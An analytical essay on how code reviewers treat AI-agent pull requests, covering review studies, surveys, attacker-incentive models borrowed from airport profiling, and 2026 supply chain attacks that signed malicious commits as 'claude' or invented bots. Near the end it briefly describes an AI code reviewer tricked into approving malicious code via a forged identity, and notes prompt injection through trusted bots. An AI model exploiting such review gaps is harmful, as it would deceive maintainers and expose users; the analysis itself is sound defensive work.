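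### What happens to agents' pull requests

Reviewers in experiments don't face their usual queue of other work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* instead examined real projects, using 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub repositories. It found no recorded review for 61% of them. Among the rest, AI alone had reviewed 59%, people alone 10%, and both 31%. People had visibly taken part in reviewing only 16% of all the pull requests.

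These figures include no human pull requests for comparison, so they can't show whether people neglect agents' work more than human work. The study therefore also looked at repositories that had both agent and human pull requests. The table gives shares of all pull requests in those repositories, including unreviewed ones.

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | Humans' pull requests (5,574) |
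|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| AI and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In the same repositories, agents' work was slightly more likely than humans' to get a review, and people took part in reviews about equally often (30.1% and 30.8%). The 61% in the wider sample must therefore reflect which repositories the agents worked in more than how reviewers respond to AI authorship.

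When people took part in reviews, they commented differently on agents' pull requests than on humans'. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, compared with under 2% on humans'. Apart from those instructions and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones.

That gap is probably overstated, because an instruction can also point out a problem. A reviewer who tells Copilot to stop a password reset from clearing the count of failed logins has found a bug as well as asked for a fix. If every instruction counts as review, the figures become 60 and 75. The comments also include "thanks" and "looks good to me", so counting them measures how active reviewers are better than how careful they are. The study didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

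Even when participation is equal, the review may not be independent, because the person commenting on an agent's change may be the developer who asked for it. Acceptance rates and merge speed are also hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether projects accept agents' pull requests more or less often than humans', and that a fast merge might mean either superficial review or justified confidence. Experiments on people can't show whether a claimed identity can sway AI reviewers, which matters because a large share of reviews are AI-only.

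### What reviewers say they do

*Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (both by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) report what 239 practitioners said about reviewing AI-written and human-written pull requests. Both began with 261 responses, excluded the same 22, and describe the participants' countries and experience identically. They evidently report the same survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

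In the first paper, 65% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, 24% trusted both equally and 11% trusted the AI-written ones more. About 61% said they wanted more evidence before approving AI-written code. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

They chose about as many methods for checking difficult logic in AI-written code as in human-written code, though, with averages of 2.9 and 3.0. For AI-written code, more of them would run or inspect the tests (65% against 52%) or rewrite part of the logic themselves (21% against 11%), and fewer would ask for clarification (50% against 71%). Over half would trust a human author's reasoning, while 15% would trust AI output because it passed the tests.

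About 58% of respondents said the expertise of the person using the AI affected their trust, while 32% said the tool's reputation did. This fits the idea that a person should be responsible for every change.

Respondents in the second paper were asked whether they would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated checks. Their answers depended on the kind of change.

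| Change | Willing if human-written | Willing if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52% | 20% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

For security-sensitive code, 78% of respondents gave the same rating under both labels, because most of them wouldn't accept anyone's change without an explanation. The label mattered most for restructuring, where respondents seem to give some weight to a person's assurance that the code's behaviour hasn't changed. Where respondents already expected a mistake to cause serious harm, the AI label made them little more cautious, which gives some support to teams that set the depth of review by risk.

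The true gaps may be smaller. The AI question always came second, which could have prompted respondents to look for a difference, and it referred to additional *human* explanation, which the first question didn't. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own habits, and people with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer.

The survey in the first paper also casts some doubt on the idea that familiarity removes the penalty. People who had reviewed many AI-written pull requests distrusted them only slightly less than people who had reviewed few, and that difference was borderline. Using AI to write code may change a person's attitude more than reviewing code that others wrote with it. Alternatively, respondents may have thought of the worst examples when asked about "AI-written pull requests" in general, while the engineers at Microsoft judged specific code.

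### How distrust can go with less reading

Reviewers who distrust AI-written code may still give it less attention than human-written code once received. In the second paper, 78% of respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

Suppose a reviewer used to spend 10 hours a week on 40 human-written pull requests, or 15 minutes each. She now also receives 40 from agents but has no more time for review. Because she distrusts the agents, she spends 50% longer on each of their pull requests than on each human one, which works out to 9 minutes and 6 minutes. She can truthfully say that she is stricter with AI, but she spends less time on each agent's pull request than she used to spend on a colleague's.

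Distrust can also lead reviewers to put off reading the code. About 13% of respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said they now review AI-written pull requests last, and 65% said a vague or generic AI-generated description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review. Some pull requests on GitHub may go unreviewed because a maintainer found them too poor to bother with. Skipping review would be sensible if those requests were later closed, but dangerous if somebody merged them anyway.

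Reviewers may also comment less on agents' work because they see less reason to teach. They often explain a correction so that the author will learn from it. In the same paper, one respondent said that reviews of human work require empathy and explanation, while reviews of AI work are "purely transactional". A reviewer could therefore read both changes with equal care and find as many bugs, but write less about the agent's. Comment counts can't distinguish less teaching from less bug-finding.

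The survey and the GitHub data can't show which explanation is right, because neither links people's survey answers to their own reviews. In a better test, researchers would plant known flaws in a normal week's review queue, vary whether the code is labelled as AI-written, and record which flaws each reviewer found.

### The incentive to hide AI use

Developers who expect disclosing AI use to hurt them have a reason not to do it. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found in four experiments with 4,439 people that people who use AI at work both expect and receive worse evaluations. In an earlier poster on this research, Reif (2024) warned that the penalty might make employees less willing to disclose AI use.

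Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 American knowledge workers. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. The company concluded that "silence is safer". The participants weren't all developers, so the size of the penalty may differ in code review.

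The incentive to hide AI use also depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer expects a labelled change to wait two extra days for review, and expects to lose the equivalent of 40 days through damaged trust if a maintainer catches her hiding AI use. Considering only her own delay, she gains from hiding it if the chance of discovery is below 2/40, or 5%. If stricter review raises the extra wait to 10 days, she gains whenever the chance is below 25%. Stricter treatment of labelled code therefore makes hiding AI use worthwhile for more people, unless detection also improves or punishment becomes harsher.

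Many developers will disclose AI use anyway, but they will then bear the delay, while those who hide it get the lighter review meant for human code. If people willing to mislead a reviewer are also less careful with their code, the rule leads reviewers to pay less attention to the changes that need it most.

Developers' expectations may matter more than reviewers' actual behavior. Even if reviewers no longer penalize AI use, a developer who thinks they do will still hide it. At Microsoft, where Butler and colleagues found no penalty, participants were also very comfortable with managers and colleagues knowing that they used AI to write code (an average of 6.2 out of 7). A team whose developers are this comfortable has less to fear from asking for labels, as long as it doesn't attach a new penalty to them.

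There is no good figure for how often developers deliberately hide AI use. The low disclosure rates in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* don't measure this, because a missing label may only mean that the developer forgot, followed a project's rule against crediting AI or didn't use AI at all. Atlassian reports that about three in four workers are open with their managers and colleagues about using AI. The rest may be hiding it or never have mentioned it, and people who hide AI use from colleagues may also hide it from a survey.

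A project can try to reverse the incentive to hide AI use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* quotes the guidelines for Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, which ask people submitting an agent's work to mark the pull request's title "for expedited processing". The mark would encourage honesty if it led to faster review, but contributors would soon stop adding it if it only led to faster rejection.

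## When unequal scrutiny helps an attacker

An attacker has more reason than an ordinary developer to choose carefully between labeling code as AI-written or human-written, because the right label may bring less review. The security expert Bruce Schneier warned in *Profiling* (2005) that a system with an easy way through and a hard way invites attackers to take the easy one. In *The Trouble with Profiling* (2012), he gave the example of Chechen groups choosing women as suicide bombers because Russian security searched women less thoroughly.

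Unequal scrutiny can still catch more accidental flaws, so a team has to weigh that gain against the help it gives attackers.

### A model with 100 changes

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers. A team has 100 hours to review 50 AI-written changes and 50 human-written ones. A reviewer who spends *h* hours on a flawed change finds the flaw with probability 1 − 2^(−*h*), so she has a 50% chance of finding it in one hour and a 75% chance in two. Six of the AI-written changes (12%) and three of the human-written ones (6%) contain a serious flaw introduced by accident. Studies disagree about the real rates.

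If every change gets an hour, the team finds 4.5 of the nine flaws. It can do better by moving time to the AI changes, where an hour is more likely to turn something up. The best split gives each AI change 1.5 hours and each human change half an hour, because at that point a further minute would find equally many flaws in either group. The team then finds

6 × (1 − 2^(−1.5)) + 3 × (1 − 2^(−0.5)) ≈ 3.88 + 0.88 = 4.76.

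That is about one extra flaw per 400 changes. Now an attacker submits a malicious change that is as hard to spot as an accidental flaw.

| | One hour each | 1.5 hours for AI, 0.5 for human |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental flaws found, out of 9 | 4.50 | 4.76 |
| Chance of finding an attack labelled AI | 50% | 65% |
| Chance of finding an attack labelled human | 50% | 29% |

An attacker who knows the rule and can choose a label will choose "human" and succeed 71% of the time instead of 50%.

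### How rare attacks have to be

Let *D* be the harm done by one accidental flaw that gets through. Let *A* be the harm to expect from attacks, per 100 changes, if review caught none of them. *A* includes only attacks that a reviewer could stop by finding the malicious code, so tampering with the build after review doesn't count. The split prevents 0.257*D* of accidental harm and adds 0.207*A* of harm from attacks. It pays only if

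*A* < (0.257 / 0.207) × *D* ≈ 1.24*D*.

If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an accidental flaw, the unequal split of scrutiny is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 8,000 changes is an attack. If an attack is 1,000 times as harmful, the limit is about one in 80,000. Hardly any team could measure a rate that low. A company whose own staff write an internal tool might reasonably guess that its rate is below the limit, but the maintainers of a popular library that accepts patches from strangers should be much less confident.

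The team could also choose a milder split. For values of *A* up to 3*D*, the best gap between the hours spent on an AI change and on a human one is

log₂[6*D* / (3*D* + *A*)].

The expected harm from accidents is 6*D* in the AI group and 3*D* in the human group. *A* is added to the human group's harm because attackers choose the human label. Without attackers, the gap in review time is one hour, as in the table. When *A* is at the break-even point of 1.24*D*, the gap is half an hour, and this milder split does better than the other two. Once *A* reaches 3*D*, the two groups are equally dangerous and every change should get the same time. Giving human changes more time than that would only make the attacker switch to the AI label.

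### When a false label costs something

So far the attacker could choose either label for free. Suppose instead that an agent wrote the malicious code and that passing it off as human-written costs the attacker *c*. If a successful attack is worth *V*, the attacker earns 0.354*V* on average by honestly labeling the code as AI-written and 0.707*V* − *c* by labeling it as human-written. The attacker will therefore use the false label unless *c* is more than about 35% of *V*. If *c* is high enough to prevent this, the split beats equal time on both counts, because the attack then has a 65% chance of being detected.

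Deleting a co-author tag takes almost no effort, and an attacker who types the code by hand doesn't even need a false label. The more an attack is worth, the more a barrier must cost the attacker to deter it. A barrier that costs $20,000 to get past would deter attacks worth up to about $57,000, but not one worth millions, and an attacker who gets past it once may be able to reuse the same false identity.

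A team that spends less time reviewing AI changes has the opposite problem. If AI changes get 0.5 hours of review and human changes get 1.5 hours, the team finds only 3.70 of the accidental flaws, and the attacker labels their change as AI-written so that its chance of detection is 29%. The attacker can do this easily if the label is only a tag that anyone can add.

Meta's system is easier to defend because it gives its looser limits to particular bots with good records. If those bots had a flaw rate of 6% and people had one of 12%, the numbers in the table would apply with the labels swapped, but the label would be much harder to fake. To submit code as Meta's refactoring tool, an outsider would have to steal its credentials or take control of it some other way. A team can therefore protect a label that means "this particular bot" much better than one that means "a human". But this doesn't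 protect against prompt injection, because the attacker's code then really does come from the bot.

### Testing airport security before an attack

Airports have faced a similar choice. In the late 1990s, the US aviation authority began using CAPS, a computer system that scored passengers by risk so that staff could search the highest-scoring ones more thoroughly. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a course at MIT, showed how a terrorist group could defeat the system without knowing the secret profile it used to score passengers. The group first sends members on ordinary flights without weapons. Passengers can tell when staff search them more closely, so the group soon learns which members the system rates as low-risk and sends one of them on the real attack.

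In their example, an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time, and the standard check 25%. If the airport picks all 8% at random, the chance of an arrest is

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%.

If airport security searches 6% of passengers because of the profile and 2% at random, a terrorist who is certain that the profile won't flag him faces only the random searches, and his chance of arrest falls to 26%. Nobody can be certain after a few flights, so Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated the test flights. After about four without a flag, the profile did worse than random selection, even when they made it quite accurate.

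This assumes that the group has members with different scores, that each member's score stays much the same between flights, and that test flights carry no risk. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, add that the argument also assumes an unlimited supply of recruits and ignores the possibility that a test will deter the terrorists.

In their counterexample, the basic check stops 20% of attacks and the thorough search stops 85%. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging a lone terrorist, who will give up if his chance of success is below 25%. His overall chance is 41% without a test flight, so he attacks. If he takes a test flight first, he learns whether the profile flags him. If it does, his chance is 15% and he gives up. If it doesn't, he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. Since the profile misses him 40% of the time, testing the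 system lowers his overall chance of success from 41% to 32%.

Code review fits Chakrabarti and Strauss's assumptions better than airport screening does. One person can open many accounts, so the supply of "recruits" is large. An attacker can test a project's review with a few harmless pull requests, and may not need those if the project is open source, because its policy and past reviews are public. An attacker whose change is rejected usually loses an account and some time, and can try another project the same day. Deterrence, which Martonosi and Barnett rightly emphasize for airports, is therefore likely to be weaker for code.

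### Searching for one offender among many

William Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), asked how often to check people if exactly one of them is an offender and the authorities know each person's risk. The checks are random and nobody keeps a record of them, so the same innocent person may face several. If person *i* is the offender with probability *pᵢ* and each check picks that person with probability *qᵢ*, finding the offender takes an average of

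Σ *pᵢ* / *qᵢ* checks.

Checking people in proportion to their risk (*qᵢ* = *pᵢ*) makes every term in the sum equal to 1, so the total is the number of people, the same as if the checks had ignored risk. The average is lowest when *qᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*, so someone nine times as risky should face three times as many checks.

Suppose a project has 100 contributors. Ten are high-risk, each with a 5% chance of being the offender, and the other 90 are each a ninth as likely to be. The table gives the average number of checks needed to find the offender.

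| How the project allocates checks | If the estimates are right | If the offender joins the low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to risk | 100 | 180 |
| By the square root of risk | 80 | 120 |

Press's proof covers only the middle column, because it assumes that the risks are known accurately and don't change in response to the checks. The last column shows what happens when an offender can adapt. Equal checking never does better than 100, but no offender can make it do worse. Press made a similar argument for equal checking in *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (UT Austin, 2010), calling it "robust against false assumptions".

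Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that an airport has only one chance to find the terrorist before the flight and can't keep checking until it succeeds. Meng therefore argues for searching the riskiest passengers first. In an example with 880 passengers and 220 searches, the terrorist escapes 15% of the time under this strategy, compared with 34% under square-root sampling and 75% under equal sampling. But nobody searches the other 660 passengers, so a terrorist who could join them would always escape. Meng accepts that terrorists may game any unequal strategy but leaves that problem out of the calculation.

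Code review resembles Meng's version of the problem because a team has one chance to stop a malicious change before release. It also resembles Press's, because a patient attacker like the one behind the XZ backdoor submits many changes, which gives reviewers repeated chances. In both versions, the benefit of concentrating scrutiny on high-risk people depends on offenders being unable to move into the low-risk group.

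### When some inequality is still right

In other models, both sides adapt, and equal checks aren't always the best defense. In *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014), attackers choose what type of person to send, and some types are more likely than others to succeed if nobody searches them. If the defenders searched all types equally, the attackers would send only the type most likely to succeed. The defenders should therefore search that type most often, and the attackers will respond by mostly sending others.

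Suppose an unchecked attack on a codebase succeeds 80% of the time from a maintainer's account and 40% from a newcomer's, and the team can check only one of the two. By the same logic, the team should check the maintainer's account two-thirds of the time, even though attackers will use it only one-third of the time. To an observer, the team would seem to be checking the wrong people. Holt and colleagues found this pattern in a laboratory game with paid participants, though the defenders searched the most dangerous types even more than was optimal in theory.

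This supports closer checks on accounts that can do more damage. It supports a rule about AI authorship only if the AI label changes what an attacker can do, for example if the project lets a certain bot edit the release script.

Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues (2013), in *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security*, found that the best-designed profiling works at least as well as no profiling, even when attackers can fake their attributes, and that the benefit grows as faking gets harder. The code review model is consistent with this, since its best split of review time becomes equal as attacks become more important. But to find that split, a team needs to know roughly how common and harmful attacks are, and a badly chosen split can do worse than equal time.

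*An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (2010) examined a system that inspects every passenger flagged by a profile by hand and sends everyone else through a screening device. If the device is good enough, adding the profile can raise costs, catch fewer attackers, make the device's alarms less reliable and inconvenience more innocent passengers. As the automated checks on all code improve, a team may likewise gain less from sorting changes by whether AI or a human wrote them.

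### Changing the assumptions

The result depends on the gap between AI and human flaw rates. The next table shows the best split for three AI rates, with the human rate fixed at 6%. The last column gives the largest value of *A* at which that split still beats equal time.

| AI flaw rate | Hours per AI change / human change | Extra accidental flaws found | Detection of an attack labelled human | Break-even |
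|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.29 / 0.71 | 0.08 | 39% | 0.67*D* |
| 12% | 1.50 / 0.50 | 0.26 | 29% | 1.24*D* |
| 18% | 1.79 / 0.21 | 0.80 | 13% | 2.20*D* |

Even if AI-written code had three times as many flaws as human-written code, splitting review time unequally would stop being worthwhile once expected losses from attacks exceeded the harm from about two accidental flaws per 100 changes. The split would also leave only 12 minutes to review each human-written change.

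Attackers try to hide their code, so malicious changes are probably harder to find than accidental flaws. If finding one takes three times as long, reviewers catch 21% of attacks with equal time, and 11% of those labelled human under the original split. The break-even rises to 2.65*D*. The split looks less harmful here only because source review catches few such attacks even with equal time.

The model also assumes a fixed number of changes, which an attacker can influence. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes models of airport screening in which the attacker arrives at a busy time, when staff have many low-risk passengers to process. An attacker with coding agents can make reviewers busy. If they add 50 harmless pull requests to the 100 in the model and the team still has only 100 hours, each change gets 40 minutes, and the chance of finding an attack falls from 50% to 37%, however the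 change is labeled. Equal scrutiny doesn't protect against this, but limiting how many open pull requests each new account can have would help.

### A minimum for every change

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum review time for every change, whatever its label. In the model, a minimum of 45 minutes leaves 1.25 hours for each AI change. The team finds 4.69 accidental flaws and has a 41% chance of finding an attack labelled human. This keeps three-quarters of the original split's benefit with less than half of its loss in security.

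Martonosi and Barnett also favour improving the check that everyone gets. When random searches are rare, they estimate the chance of stopping an attacker as

*Q* ≈ *p* + *Ce*,

where *p* is the chance that the basic check works, *C* is the chance that the profile picks out the attacker, and *e* is how much a thorough search adds. With their admittedly rough guesses of 20%, 50% and 30%, *Q* is 35%. Raising it to 40% takes an improvement of five points in the basic check, or about 17 points in the profile. If an attacker can choose a label freely, *C* is zero and only the basic check is left.

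This compares improvements of equal size, but improving a check for everyone usually takes more resources than improving it for one group. In code review, that difference matters more for human reading time than for automated checks.

If a team added 25 hours of review for AI changes and left human changes at an hour each, it would find 5.38 accidental flaws, and an attack labelled human would still face a 50% chance of detection. If the team spread the new hours evenly instead, it would find 5.22 accidental flaws but raise the chance of catching an attack to 58%. Extra checks for AI code therefore don't help attackers, but they may still be the wrong use of the time.

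### Random deep reviews

Schneier recommends random extra searches because they create enough uncertainty to discourage attackers. In code review, extra time on some changes leaves less for the others. Suppose the team picks ten of the 100 changes at random for a four-hour review and gives the other 90 about 40 minutes each. It would find 3.84 accidental flaws, compared with 4.5 if it spent an hour on each change, and its chance of catching an ordinary attack would fall from 50% to 43%. Reviewers find more in the first hour on a change than in the fourth, so concentrating the time is inefficient.

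Deep reviews make more sense against attacks that a quick reading would never expose. If a four-hour review finds such an attack 90% of the time and a one-hour review never does, the lottery catches 9% of these attacks, while giving every change equal time catches none. If the attack takes ten separate changes, any of which could reveal it under a deep review, the chance of catching it rises to 61%, so the lottery works better against a patient attacker who makes many small changes than against one who needs a single change.

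The attacker must not be able to escape the draw. If the project announces that it has picked a pull request and lets the contributor withdraw it, she can resubmit the code from another account. The project should make the draw after the contributor has finished the change, and review it even if she withdraws it. It also has to make sure the reviewers work carefully. *TrustChain-Review* (2026) models code review as a game in which reviewers, too, can choose between careful and superficial work, and the platform sets the rewards, penalties and audits. To check this, a second person could repeat a few of the deep reviews without seeing the first reviewer's conclusions.

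A project also has an advantage over an airport, because merged code stays available for inspection. If a deep review exposes an attacker, the project can recheck everything that account submitted, including changes that reviewers approved after a few minutes' reading.

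## Who attackers pretended to be in recent supply chain attacks

Under the model, attackers who can choose any label will choose the one that gets the least scrutiny. Recent attackers have posed as bots, an AI assistant and people, and their choices are good evidence of which names they expected people to overlook. But most of them had stolen credentials and could add code without anyone's approval, so their choices are much weaker evidence of which names help malicious code pass review.

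Each case involves two identities: the name on the commit, which anyone can type, and the account that uploaded it, which an attacker has to create, earn or steal.

### Bots that never existed

On 18 May 2026, attackers added 5,718 malicious commits to 5,561 GitHub repositories in about six hours. The commits changed the projects' automated workflows to send passwords and other secrets to the attackers. According to Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours*, the attackers gave the commits invented authors with official-sounding names: build-bot, auto-ci, ci-bot and pipeline-bot. The commit messages described routine jobs such as speeding up the build.

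Nobody reviewed these commits before they took effect. StepSecurity, a company that protects automated workflows, says the attackers picked repositories with weak branch protection and pushed straight to the main branch without opening a pull request. Hackread reports that the attackers used fake accounts with random names. A new account can't normally push to a stranger's project, so they presumably also had stolen credentials.

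The bot names could therefore help only after the commits had arrived. The best evidence that they did comes from Tiledesk, an open source live chat platform. SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack* reports that a commit by "build-bot" entered Tiledesk's code on 18 May. Between 19 and 21 May, the maintainer published new versions from the compromised code "without realizing it", in the words of the security company SafeDep. StepSecurity lists seven of them. The maintainer may have seen the commit and taken it for routine maintenance, or may never have looked at the project's history, in which case the bot name made no difference.

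In some projects the attackers replaced an existing workflow with a backdoor they could trigger later. Using a bot's name helps more in these cases, because the backdoor works only until somebody notices and removes it.

SafeDep's scanner found malicious scripts hidden among otherwise clean files despite the "build-bot" disguise. The disguise then helped the investigators, because SafeDep could search for other commits with the email address behind "build-bot", and it found thousands.

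### "Claude" as the author

Attackers put the name "claude" on malicious commits in at least three campaigns in 2026. The first targeted the business software company SAP on 29 April. SAP's *Mini Shai Hulud npm Developer Package Supply Chain Attack* (2026) confirms that attackers had put malware that could steal credentials in some of its open source packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai Hulud and SAP Compromise* traced part of the attack to a commit with "claude" listed as its author. GitHub's record of the workflow started by this commit lists a real SAP developer, and SafeDep concluded that the attackers had taken over that person's account.

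Mend's *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP* (2026) instead reports that the attackers used GitHub access that the developer had granted to Claude Code, which would make this an attack through a real AI agent. The evidence favours SafeDep's account. GitHub had not verified the commit's signature, and Endor Labs also attributes the upload to a compromised GitHub account. But these records don't rule out that the malware worked through an agent logged in as the developer, as the agents at Bashi AI were logged in as Manji. Neither account suggests that Claude wrote the malicious code.

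If SafeDep is right, the name misled a security company about how the attackers got in. It is very unlikely to have misled a reviewer, because the attackers pushed the commit to a side branch, where nobody had to approve it. They used the commit to change how SAP released its packages. According to Mend's timeline, they made the first of these changes at 11:23 UTC and published a malicious package two minutes later. For another of the four packages, SafeDep found no suspicious commit. The attackers had probably stolen the publishing token of a genuine SAP bot, so there was no source code change to review.

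The second campaign was IronWorm, which JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) described in June. A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next, and this one used stolen credentials to infect other projects each victim could access. JFrog found 57 malicious commits in nine GitHub organizations. The commits listed "claude" as their author, but GitHub's logs showed that they came from the account of a developer whose credentials the malware had stolen.

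IronWorm also gave each commit the date of the project's last genuine change so that it would look like old work. But this made one "claude" commit implausible, because it appeared to be about 13 years old and Claude didn't exist then.

The IronWorm malware used Claude's name when it added a program to a project's build. JFrog also found code in it for altering automated workflows under the name of Dependabot or Renovate, two bots that update libraries, or GitHub's own automation, but nobody has seen this second disguise in use. The attacker had apparently thought about who would normally make each kind of change. Maintainers who watched only for suspicious AI commits would miss the workflow changes.

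### The keyv worm's choice of branches

The third and largest campaign began on 4 August 2026 with keyv, a widely used JavaScript library for storing data. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports over 1,300 compromised package versions, from packages with a combined two billion downloads a month. The download figure reflects the packages' popularity, not how many computers the worm infected.

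Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that the worm's commits listed "claude" as the author and had a message about updating the configuration. The commits planted files that ran the malware when someone opened the project in certain coding tools, so a reviewer who downloaded such a branch and opened it in one of those tools could have infected her computer before reading any code.

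Some of these commits may have carried GitHub's "Verified" badge. Juan Aguirre, in *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"*, inferred this from the malware's code, which creates commits through a GitHub service that signs them automatically, regardless of who requests them. By contrast, Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, found that the attacker's first commits to keyv, made in the human maintainer's name, were unsigned. If Aguirre is right, a developer who relied on the badge would have been more suspicious of the commits in the maintainer's name than of the worm's.

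Aguirre also thinks the worm spread through these commits from two families of packages to more than 400 packages. Likhith and Elastic say it spread more directly, by using stolen npm credentials to publish infected versions of every package the victim controlled. Their explanation better fits the speed of the attack, since the first infected package from another owner appeared about three minutes after the malicious keyv release. If they are right, most of the infected packages never had a "claude" commit for anyone to review.

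Aguirre reports that, according to the security company Aikido, the worm added its files to as many as 50 branches in each project but skipped those belonging to Dependabot and Copilot. It skipped them even though it was posing as an AI assistant and another automated commit would have blended in best there. Aguirre's explanation is that people treat those branches as disposable, and the worm was meant to reach branches that developers work on and eventually merge.

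The worm may have skipped these branches for a more mundane reason. Upwind tells victims to look for a branch that the worm created with a name like one of Dependabot's. Skipping all branches with such names would also have kept the worm from adding its files to that branch. Under either explanation, the skipping doesn't show that the attackers expected closer review on Dependabot's and Copilot's branches.

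Investigators disagree about whether the name "claude" helped the attackers or the people looking for them. Cycode's *No install required* warns that anyone who sorts commits by author will look for a misbehaving AI agent and miss the hijacked human account. Elastic recommends searching for the worm's commits by author name and commit message. The name probably helps an attacker most in a project where Claude commits code every day, because a commit by "claude" stands out in a project that has never used it.

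### Attacks in a person's name

The keyv attack started when someone took over the GitHub account of the library's maintainer, Jared Wray. By 09:02 UTC, the attacker had pushed a malicious commit under his name straight to the main branch. According to Likhith, the commit looked like an ordinary release, with small version changes in 26 other files. The attacker also added a test to make the malicious addition look like an intended feature, then deleted the test 21 minutes later.

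The project's own release process published the malicious package at 09:35. The package had a valid attestation, as in the TanStack attack. The first public warning came at 10:17, an hour and a quarter after the malicious commit.

Wray's name was a better disguise than "claude" in one respect, because it matched the account that pushed the commit. GitHub now records who pushed each commit. That record would help expose the mismatch in the "claude" case, which JFrog had to find in the logs, but it would have shown nothing odd about a release that Wray's account pushed in Wray's name.

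The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor posed as a helpful volunteer instead of stealing an account. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to its only maintainer. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan gradually became a trusted co-maintainer with the power to publish releases, and in February and March 2024 published two versions containing a backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on many of the world's servers.

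Other people could read most of Jia Tan's changes, but as a maintainer, Jia Tan didn't need their approval. The malicious code was also hard to find by reading, because much of it was in compressed fake test files, and a script needed to activate it was in the release packages but not in the public repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. Most systems did not yet have the affected versions.

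The XZ attack is the best example of an attacker earning lighter scrutiny. The attacker, under the name Jia Tan, worked for more than two years to earn it, whereas writing "claude" in an author field takes almost no effort. This fits the model, since only an attacker who expects a very valuable result will work that hard for a label. But Jia Tan benefited from being a maintainer with a good record, and simply being human would have done little for an unknown contributor.

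In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested how maintainers treat unknown human contributors by sending the Linux kernel's maintainers a handful of patches under invented names. They intended each patch to introduce a flaw while appearing to fix something, and they presented the experiment as evidence that such patches could succeed. After the experiment caused an uproar in 2021, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board examined the patches and found that maintainers had rejected or ignored all the flawed ones. The one patch that maintainers accepted was correct, because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break.

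This is one of the few public cases in which deliberately bad code, submitted under a false identity, went through ordinary review. The result is encouraging, but there were too few patches to establish how often maintainers catch such attempts. The case also doesn't show whether an AI label would have made the maintainers more or less careful, because every patch was submitted under a human name.

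An AI reviewer can also give weight to a claimed identity. SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* describes a test in which an AI reviewer approved malicious code under a trusted developer's forged name, though the testers had told it to approve well-known developers automatically.

### How far the incidents support the model

The table compares the cases by whether a reviewer could have stopped the malicious code before it ran or reached users.

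| Case | Name on the commits | Source of the attacker's access | Opportunity for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megalodon | Invented bots | Probably stolen credentials | None, because the attackers pushed to the main branch |
| SAP packages | "claude" | A developer's account and probably a bot's token | None |
| IronWorm | "claude" | A developer's stolen credentials | None reported |
| First keyv releases | The real maintainer | The maintainer's hijacked account | None, because the attacker pushed to the main branch |
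| Later keyv worm commits | "claude" | Each victim's stolen credentials | Possible if someone proposed merging an infected branch |
| XZ | A person with an invented or unknown identity | Maintainer's rights, earned over about two years | Limited |
| Minnesota patches | Invented people | None needed | Full |

The 2026 attacks came closest to the model's situation when the keyv worm added files to branches that developers might later propose for merging. A reviewer could then have found unfamiliar configuration files attributed to Claude in a colleague's pull request and approved them. None of the analyses documents a reviewer doing so. The worm caused most of its known damage within hours, before many projects would have reviewed such a branch.

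The incidents better support the model's assumption that attackers can change labels easily. Wiz's *Supply Chain Campaign Targets SAP npm Packages with Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026) attributes the SAP attack with high confidence to the group TeamPCP, because the malware encrypted stolen data with the same key as in the group's earlier attacks. According to Mend, the same attackers had recently compromised a tool from the password manager Bitwarden and put the name of a real Bitwarden developer on their commit. In the SAP attack, their next campaign, they posed as an AI assistant instead. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) lists a third disguise among the signs of the SAP malware, a branch with a misspelling of Dependabot's name.

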